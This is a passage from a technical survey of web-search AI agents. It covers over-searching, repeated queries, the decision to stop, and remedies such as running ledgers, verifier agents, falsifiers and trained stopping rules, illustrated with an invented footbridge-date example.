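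The researchers raised the search limit for one of these models, o4-mini, step by step from zero to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions peaked at a limit of around seven. Over the whole range, correct refusals fell from 52.3% to 46.3%, while the number of tokens used per correct response rose nearly thirteenfold.

One likely cause is that people seldom write pages about what nobody knows. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Models declined to answer less than a fifth of the time when all the relevant documents seemed to support an answer, but about nine times in ten or more when all of them indicated that the question was unanswerable. An agent that keeps looking for support will therefore tend to find some, even for a question with a false premise.

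Xie and colleagues also cut each run short at different points to find the fewest searches that still produced a correct response. They estimate that, on questions the models got right, the models made 70.5% more searches than they needed. This measure counts any search that confirms a correct answer as wasted, even though the agent couldn't have known at the time that its answer was correct.

Agents can also search too much and too little within the same run. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two small trained agents, R1-Searcher and Search-R1. They could have answered 20.2% and 27.7% of their search steps from memory, respectively, but 63% and 34% of the steps they took without searching contained errors. A rule that only adds or only removes searches would fix one problem and worsen the other.

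### New queries, old pages

Even when an agent does keep searching, each query tends to bring back less that is new. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ITER*, analysed 26,482 runs of Tongyi DeepResearch in which each search returned ten documents. All ten were new on the first search, 7.6 on the second and 6.6 on the third. From the eighth search onward, only 3.9 were new on average. More than half of the documents that the agent had opened came back in a later search, often as the top result. (The researchers trained a search engine to take the agent's earlier queries into account, which belongs with the remedies in the next section.)

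Agents also repeat queries. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) reports that they tend to alternate between substantially rewriting a query and resubmitting an old one. In *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), which covers more than 14 million real search requests, repetition reached 43% by the ninth step of fact-seeking sessions. The logs don't record whether the answers were right, so some of this repetition may have been careful checking.

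Other evidence suggests that repeating similar searches is usually wasteful. Liu and Zhu found that agents with more near-identical consecutive queries tended to be less accurate (a rank correlation of −0.83), although the study compared only a handful of agents. Making FIRE stop searching after two very similar queries or sets of results cut its search costs by a third, from $0.44 to $0.29, without hurting performance. Prompting the model to write more varied queries brought no further improvement.

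A new document may also come from the same original source as one the agent has already found. *CMASS* (2026), a set of tests for search agents, uses a collection of 553 million documents, 39.6% of which have at least one duplicate or near-duplicate, not counting reworded copies.

The table shows what each of the main studies changed or observed, and whether it measured the new evidence that resulted.

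| Study | Searching | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pavlíček and colleagues | Varied the search method | Measured how often the complete evidence reached the model |
| Xie and colleagues, on FIRE | Forced extra searches | Not measured |
| McCleary and Ghawaly | Varied the search limit | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues, on budgets | Varied the limit and counted searches made | Not measured |
| Xie and colleagues, on over-searching | Varied the search limit | Classified documents as supporting an answer or not |
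| Wu and colleagues | Observed which steps needed a search | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues, on repeated results | Observed successive queries | Counted documents not seen before |
| FutureSearch | Observed six similar queries | Noted the same four or five sources |

None of these studies varied or counted independent roots. They give good reasons not to add searches indiscriminately, but they do not test whether a search that reaches a second root improves an answer.

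### What an extra check is worth

An extra check is worth making when the errors it prevents cost more than the check. Let $e$ be the chance that the current answer is wrong, $d$ the chance that the check corrects a wrong answer, and $h$ the chance that it makes the agent abandon a right one. If a wrong answer costs $L$ and the check costs $c$, the check pays for itself when

$$\bigl[e\,d - (1-e)\,h\bigr]\,L > c$$

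A check usually costs little. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the Gemini agent with a limit of 100 cost 9.9 cents per question, including running the model, for about 16 searches and page visits. That is roughly 0.6 cents each, so we can suppose that a check costs one cent.

The footbridge agent was 80% sure of 1931, so $e$ is 0.2. Suppose that opening the council minutes would correct a wrong date 90% of the time and mislead the agent about a right one 1% of the time. The bracket is then $0.2 \times 0.9 - 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.172$, and the check is worth making if a wrong date would cost more than about six cents.

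If ten pages each had an even chance of copying the first, the search for "footbridge opened 1931" would find support for a false date about 99.9% of the time, so it could correct a wrong date in at most about one case in a thousand. Even if it never damaged a right answer, the bracket would be only 0.0002, and a wrong date would have to cost at least $50 to justify spending the same cent. Repeating the query would add to the cost without improving the odds, because the same pages would come back. The formula also leaves out the harm done if a second citation persuades the user not to check.

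The risk of changing a right answer to a wrong one matters more when most answers are already right. In FIRE's results, for example, forcing at least one search helped the system catch about six more of the 159 false claims, but it also rejected about 14 more of the 472 true ones. Forcing a search is therefore worthwhile only if accepting a false claim is more than twice as bad as rejecting a true one. That might be the case for a hospital checking drug doses, but probably not for someone checking a quiz answer.

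## Which changes make agents check better?

Opening the council minutes would have helped the footbridge agent far more than a second search for "1931", though both checks take about the same effort. A remedy therefore has to change which checks an agent makes, not only how many. Researchers have tried showing the agent a record of what it has not yet verified, handing its answer to a second agent, searching deliberately for counter-evidence, and teaching the agent to recognise when it has enough evidence.

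### A running record of what is unverified

Ko and colleagues turned their Epistemic Ledger, the table they use to grade finished runs, into a tool that the agent sees while it works. They call this version LiveLedger. It runs after every search or page visit:

1. An updater model reads the agent's latest reasoning, its action and the text that came back.
2. It adds any new candidate answers to the table.
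3. For each candidate, it marks every condition in the question as satisfied, refuted or unknown, and notes the evidence.
4. The agent receives the new table before it writes its next thought.

The ReAct agents update their own tables. Tongyi DeepResearch was not trained on such tables, so a separate model fills them in and attaches them to the search results. The test used the same 215 questions as before.

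| Agent | Right answers | Underverified answers | Turns per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, 120b | 39.1% → 50.7% | 76.3% → 49.8% | 43.8 → 41.6 |
| ReAct, 20b | 36.3% → 41.4% | 62.8% → 57.7% | 41.4 → 37.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% → 58.9% | 52.1% → 51.4% | 48.1 → 16.9 |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of "up to 26.5" and "up to 11.6", sometimes with a percent sign. Both figures are percentage points from the larger ReAct agent. In relative terms, the agent's underverified answers fell by 35% and its correct answers rose by 30%.

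Tongyi DeepResearch got only about five more answers right out of 215, which could be noise. The clearer benefit was that it reached the same accuracy in about a third of the turns. The turn counts leave out the updater's work after each turn, so the real saving is smaller.

Ko and colleagues also tested a simple reminder on the larger ReAct agent. Whenever the agent was about to answer, they made it continue with a prompt to check whether it had verified every condition, up to three times. Underverified answers fell to 52.9%, almost as far as with the table, but right answers rose only to 41.3%, and the average run grew to 70.5 turns. The reminder mostly led the agent to finish verifying answers that were already right, whereas the table also helped it drop wrong candidates.

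The fall in underverified answers may overstate the improvement for the larger ReAct agent, because the same model fills in both the table that guides the agent and the table that grades it. The agent can therefore improve its grade by matching how that model tends to fill in the table. Accuracy is better evidence because GPT-5 judged it separately against the benchmark's answers.

The table also introduced new errors. Bare assertions rose by 7.9 points for Tongyi DeepResearch and 5.6 for the smaller ReAct agent. Ko and colleagues suspect the cause is truncated search snippets, which can contain the right keywords without the context that would show they don't support the condition. The table doesn't assess the quality of pages either, and five of the wrong answers that the Ledger had verified relied on unreliable or outdated pages.

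*PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, combines a shared record with a separate check on each finding. It breaks a question into subquestions, records which depend on which, and stores each finding with its evidence. On 150 questions from a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection, adding this plan and record raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.3%. When the system found a new name and continued its research, the name appeared in a later search 77% of the time with the record and 32% without it. Part of the record's benefit may therefore come from carrying findings into later searches, rather than from showing what is still unverified.

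### A second agent as verifier

A *verifier* is a separate model call or agent that checks a candidate answer produced by another. The case for using one depends on answers being easier to check than to find. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of identifying a 1992 video game from clues about its series. The first game in the series appeared in a record book, and the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game may mean considering dozens of candidates, but checking any one of them takes a few lookups. On BrowseComp questions, the open-weight model GLM-4.5 made an average of 75.3 tool calls to find an answer and 18.0 to check one.

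Their procedure has four steps:

1. The search agent attempts the question several times, independently.
2. For each answer, a verifier lists the conditions in the question and searches for evidence that the answer meets them.
3. The verifier scores the answer by the share of conditions that the search results confirm.
4. The system picks the answer with the highest score, or adds up the scores of matching answers and picks the highest total.

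Zeng and colleagues tested this on 100 BrowseComp questions. GLM-4.5's most common answer in eight attempts was right 35.7% of the time. Adding the verifier raised this to 45% and used about 100 extra tool calls. Increasing the number of attempts to 32 without a verifier raised it to only 40.8% and used about 560 extra calls. With so few questions, the four-point gap between the two methods could be due to chance, but the verifier clearly needed fewer calls. A second model, K2, showed the same pattern.

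A verifier can only choose among answers the agent has already found. This still leaves plenty of room for improvement, because K2 found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on about 34% of questions, but its most common answer was right on only about 12%. Getting the full improvement takes many tool calls. The strongest GLM-4.5 system reached 54% with 32 attempts per question and four checks of each attempt, which would take about 4,700 tool calls per question at the average numbers given above.

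Checking an answer saves little searching over finding it when the question asks for a single fact, as the footbridge question does. For example, one question in xbench-DeepSearch asks for the maximum context length of OpenAI's codex-1 agent, and confirming the answer, 192,000 tokens, takes nearly as much searching as finding it. On that benchmark, the verifier raised GLM-4.5's accuracy only from 67.6% to 68.0%.

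Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, try to make checking more selective. Their system, DeepVerifier, asks only about the points where the agent probably went wrong:

1. A model summarises the run, listing each source and what the agent took from it.
2. It compares the summary with a list of common failures and flags suspicious behaviour.
3. It writes at most three yes-or-no questions, each paired with a source that should settle it.
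4. An agent with web access answers the questions.
5. A judge scores the original answer from 1 to 4. If the score is 1 or 2, the search agent tries again, with up to three instructions on what to do differently.

The list of failures came from 555 errors that two annotators marked in failed runs. The largest group was errors in finding sources, including consulting the wrong evidence and relying on generic searches.

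Wan and colleagues compared DeepVerifier with two simpler checkers on web questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Their percentages imply the following counts for 90 answers, 42 of them wrong.

| Checker | Wrong answers rejected (of 42) | Right answers rejected (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that cannot search | 6 | 0 |
| Agent that checks the whole task | 20 | 3 |
| DeepVerifier | 30 | 10 |

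The agent that checked the whole task tended to solve it again, and so repeated the original agent's mistakes. DeepVerifier's narrower questions caught about 50% more errors, but it also rejected more than three times as many right answers. This trade-off gets worse as agents improve. If 80 of every 100 answers were right and the rejection rates stayed the same, DeepVerifier would reject about 14 wrong answers and 17 right ones.

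A rejection only leads to another attempt, so the agent can still give a right answer again after it has been rejected. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy on all of GAIA's 165 development questions rose from about 52% to 60% after four rounds of feedback, then fell to about 59% after ten. On BrowseComp it rose from 5% to 10% and ended at 9%. Early rounds correct many wrong answers, but later rounds correct few and still overturn some right ones. Stopping after three or four rounds would therefore avoid these later losses and save money, although Wan and colleagues could identify the best round only after seeing the results. GPT-4.1, which like Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, gained just three points on GAIA.

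*PANINI-DR* is a newer test of verification, using gpt-oss-120b. Its verifier checks whether the evidence cited for each finding supports it and rules out plausible alternatives, but does not run a fresh search. A rejected finding goes back to the researching agent for more work. Removing the verifier, along with some automatic checks on citations, lowered accuracy on the BrowseComp questions by 16 points. Of 101 findings that the verifier accepted after an earlier rejection, 77 had a new answer or new sources.

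The full *PANINI-DR* system used about 7.3 times as much computation as the next-best system. Turali and colleagues also ran the next-best system eight times and took its most common answer, which gave it slightly more computation than *PANINI-DR*. It reached 64.7%, compared with 73.3% for *PANINI-DR*, so computation alone does not explain the gain. Allowing more rounds of verification did not consistently help.

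### When the verifier finds the same wrong page

A verifier can repeat the footbridge agent's mistake. In Zeng and colleagues' system, the verifier uses the same model and search tool as the search agent, with a different prompt. It counts a condition as verified when search results explicitly support that condition. Given the answer "1931", it would have only one condition to check. It would search for a footbridge that opened in 1931, find the local-history page or the travel page, and give the answer a perfect score.

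The earlier limit for copied pages also applies to verifiers. If $s$ is the chance that the verifier's evidence comes from the same original source as the agent's, and the verifier always approves in that case, its approval multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by at most $1/s$. Running the verifier four times and averaging the scores, as Zeng and colleagues do, reduces variation in the model's judgment but doesn't change $s$ if all four runs read the same page. The verifier can still catch a misreading or notice that the page is about another bridge.

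The objection is weaker when a question has several conditions. A wrong video game might match the release year, but it is unlikely to also match the conditions about the record book and the Chinese dub, and one false page is unlikely to support all three. Most of the evidence for verifiers comes from questions like this. It shows that verifiers are good at rejecting candidates that don't fit, which is a different skill from detecting that a well-fitting answer comes from a bad source.

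A verifier saves effort by starting with the answer, but it may then put that answer in its query, which makes the check less independent. With the video game, it can search for the game's name and "release year" without adding "1992", so a page with a different year can still come up. With the footbridge, the year is the answer, so a verifier that leaves it out has to answer the original question again, which takes as much work as the first search did. For one date, that is still little work and probably worth it.

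DeepVerifier avoids part of the problem by choosing a source before it asks its question. The question "Do the council minutes record the opening in 1931?" contains the answer, but its wording can't change the 1934 date in the minutes. Agents also lose marks under its guidelines for relying on secondary sources. But the guidelines don't require the new source to have a different evidence root, and Wan and colleagues measured whether the verifier's verdicts were right, not where its evidence came from. If the system chose another local travel site, the second check would be no better than the first.

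### Searching for evidence against the answer

Another approach is to give the second agent the job of refuting the answer. Dou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FALCA*, call this agent the Falsifier. It challenges candidates during the search, before the main agent builds further work on them:

1. The main agent searches as usual and keeps several possible answers in play.
2. At checkpoints, it condenses its work into a summary, a list of conditions and a list of candidates.
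3. A separate Falsifier takes each candidate and searches for evidence against it before looking for evidence in its favour.
4. The Falsifier returns "reject", "survive" or "uncertain", with its sources and suggestions for further searches.
5. The main agent continues with these reports added to its summary.

The Falsifier can return "survive" only if it finds nothing against a candidate and has direct evidence that the candidate meets the main conditions. In one run, the main agent had settled on Alibaba as the answer to a question about a company. The Falsifier found that the year Alibaba listed on the stock market, its chief financial officer's background and the date of that officer's appointment did not fit. The main agent then switched to VNET, the correct answer.

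Dou and colleagues tested the system on five benchmarks with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. Its average score was 51.8 with an ordinary set-up and 55.5 with an untrained Falsifier. More than half of that gain came from a benchmark on collecting long lists of facts, and the GAIA score fell by 2.9 points. They then trained the model on successful runs and used reinforcement learning to reward right answers, progress on each part of the question, and useful individual steps. This raised the average to 64.7. So a Falsifier helps only a little when the model has not learned to use its reports.

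When the researchers removed the Falsifier from the trained system, the average fell 12 points to 52.8. This is the best evidence that the step matters, but the Falsifier combines a second agent, a context without the main agent's full history, and an instruction to refute. To separate their effects, researchers would need to compare the Falsifier with a second agent that has the same tools and training but checks the answer neutrally. The instruction alone seems to be a weak remedy, since Xiao and Yu got mixed results when they told agents to search against their leading hypothesis.

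The trained system used a lot of compute, averaging about 80 turns and 8.7 million tokens. It may also reject right answers, because a page with a wrong date can appear to refute them. The Falsifier uses the same search tools as the main agent and starts from the main agent's summary. If every page the tools return copies the local-history page, the Falsifier will find nothing to contradict it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToE*, build the search for counter-evidence into a fact-checking system. The name stands for "Tree of Evidence". To check a claim, the system

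1. picks one of eight actions, using a small trained network. One action searches for counter-evidence, six search particular kinds of source, such as Wikipedia or fact-checking sites, and the last stops the search
2. has a language model write the query, read the results and label each page as supporting, refuting or neutral
3. estimates how likely the claim is to be true, and how reliable that estimate is
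4. splits the claim into two to four smaller claims if the reliability is below 0.7, and checks those in the same way
5. combines the results into a verdict.

The network receives a reward when a search makes the estimate more reliable or changes it in either direction, minus a small penalty for each search. Rewarding changes to the estimate makes sense because a search that can only confirm a claim will rarely change the estimate. But the network also receives a bonus for each new piece of evidence, up to four per search, and the training labels for reliability depend partly on the number of sources and whether they agree. Several copies of one report could therefore increase the reward and make a false claim look well supported. The language model labels pages as primary reports or republications, but the system doesn't check whether two pages come from the same original source.

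Removing the counter-evidence action lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 63.3% overall, and from 75% to 50% on false claims. These percentages exactly fit a set of 30 claims, 12 of them false, that the researchers describe collecting by hand. If that was the test set, the drop amounts to five claims, three of them false. The system also took fewer steps without the action (4.0 instead of 5.4), so some of the loss may come from searching less. Removing social-media searches lowered overall accuracy by just as much. The ablation isolates the counter-evidence action, but it is much too small to measure the action's effect.

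With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, *ToE* also correctly classified 64% of a set of deliberately misleading claims, compared with 40% for the best alternative. But every claim in that set is false, so a system that leaned towards answering "false" would score well whatever evidence it found.

### Learning when the evidence is enough

The remaining remedies concern the decision to stop. A model that learns from examples of well-timed stops may pick up the wrong cue, such as stopping when a conversation is long or when the last reply sounds confident. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, address this with pairs of examples that differ mainly in whether the decisive fact is present. In their medical test, one agent questions a simulated patient, and a separate model attempts a diagnosis after each reply. They build the training data as follows:

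1. They find a reply that raises the diagnostic model's success rate by at least 50%.
2. They replace that last question and reply with another pair that leaves the success rate below 30%.
3. They label the original conversation "terminate" and the altered one "continue".
4. A language model writes a reason for each label, and the agent trains on the reasons and labels together.

Liu and colleagues also adapted the method to mathematics, where they remove several consecutive reasoning steps instead of one reply. They compare each trained model with a rule that always stops at the model's average stopping point, to separate good timing from stopping earlier or later overall. They report that *CaRT* improved efficiency and success in both domains compared with other fine-tuning methods.

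Most of the work comes before the agent is used, because the developers need problems with known answers and an estimate of the success rate at every possible stopping point. Once trained, the agent only has to write a short justification before each decision.

The experiments did not include web search, where an agent must also check whether its sources are independent. This problem doesn't arise in the medical test, because every reply comes from the same patient. Suppose a developer trained a search agent on questions like the footbridge one and labelled a stop as good whenever the answer was right. Many runs that ended with a page and its copy would get that label, because many copied dates are correct, and the agent would learn that two matching pages are enough. A better training pair would be two runs that differ only in the second page, which is a copy in the first run and comes from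 a separate record in the second. Only the second run should be labelled "terminate".

*CaRT* trains the decision itself. An alternative is to estimate how much the agent has left to find and use that estimate in an explicit stopping rule. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent the summary of a hidden document and has the agent retrieve all the other passages. The documents are 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine-learning research. The researchers know the whole document, so they can calculate exactly what share the agent has found. The best agents found 42.5% of the Wikipedia passages and 29.2% of the survey passages.

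They then ask a model to estimate the share found, and correct the estimate in three steps:

1. On documents set aside for the purpose, they measure the distance between the model's estimate $\hat{c}$ and the true share.
2. They choose a margin $\hat{q}$ large enough to cover about 90% of those errors.
3. On a new document, they treat the true share as lying between $\hat{c} - \hat{q}$ and $\hat{c} + \hat{q}$. The agent may stop when the lower end reaches a chosen target $\delta$:

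$$\hat{c} - \hat{q} \ge \delta$$

The intervals from this method, called conformal prediction, contained the true share about 90% of the time, as intended, but they were very wide. On Wikipedia, the margin ranged from 0.38 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.74 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Even when gpt-oss-120b estimates that it has found everything, the lower end of its interval is only 62%, so it would never stop under a rule that requires 70%. Four of the six models gave estimates less accurate than always guessing the average share. All six overestimated the share when they had found almost nothing, which is when stopping does the most harm.

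The correction takes little compute once calibrated, but its guarantee covers only new cases that resemble the calibration set. On the open web, nobody knows which passages would make up a complete set. Like the rewards for honest confidence, the method corrects a number without improving the evidence behind it.

Kim and colleagues got better results by changing what the agent sees. Removing repeated passages from the search history of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, raised the share it found on Wikipedia from 27.5% to 41.0%. Showing it an outline of the hidden article with the missing passages marked raised the share to 57.6%. Agents have no such outline in ordinary use, but the result supports the idea behind LiveLedger that an agent searches better when it can see what is missing.

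### The footbridge question under each remedy

These remedies change different parts of the search, and only some would have led the footbridge agent towards the council minutes. The last column below is a judgment based on how each system works, because nobody has run them on this invented case.

| Remedy | What it changes | Would it catch the wrong year? |
|---|---|---|
| LiveLedger | When to stop, and which conditions to search for | No. The first page already satisfies the only condition |
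| *PANINI-DR* | Who judges, and which subquestion comes next | Probably not. Both cited pages give 1931 |
| Asymmetric verification | Who judges | Probably not. The verifier would find the same pages |
| DeepVerifier | Who judges, and what to search for | Yes, if it names the minutes as a source |
| *FALCA* | What to search for, and who judges | Quite possibly, if its queries leave room for other years |
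| *ToE* | What to search for | Possibly, for the same reason |
| *CaRT* | When to stop | Not without training pairs that involve copied pages |
| *SeekerGym*'s estimates | When to stop | Only by keeping the search going until the agent opens the minutes |

LiveLedger might even make the agent stop sooner. After the agent read the local-history page, LiveLedger's table would show the opening year as satisfied, leaving no gap to fill. The agent would then give the same wrong answer after one search instead of two, although the answer might look less certain with only one citation.

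DeepVerifier is the most likely to catch the error because it checks where an answer came from. A summary of the run would show a date from a local-history page that cites no source, then the same date on a travel page. Reliance on secondary sources is one of the faults DeepVerifier looks for, so the obvious follow-up question is whether the council's records agree. The agent answering it would open the minutes and find 1934. The DRNOISE instruction to check summaries against records would also direct the agent to the records, with almost no overhead.

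A Falsifier would probably search for signs that the bridge did not exist in 1931, or for accounts of its construction. The minutes were already in the agent's first set of results, so they should come up again. If the Falsifier searched only for pages that explicitly deny the 1931 date, it would find none, because the clerk wrote the minutes years before anyone made that mistake.

None of the experiments on these remedies tested source independence. They measured right answers, satisfied conditions, correct verdicts or passages found, and an agent can improve on all of these while still counting a copy as a second source. The judge that Zhao and colleagues trained checks whether sources share an origin, but it grades an answer after the search and cannot look for another record.

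Researchers could test whether each remedy helps agents recognize independent sources by running it on two versions of the same collection. In one version, the second page supporting the answer copies the first, and in the other it draws on a separate record. A remedy that detects copying should make the agent search further in the first version and let it stop in the second. If it adds the same number of searches in both, it has made the agent more cautious but no better at judging its sources.
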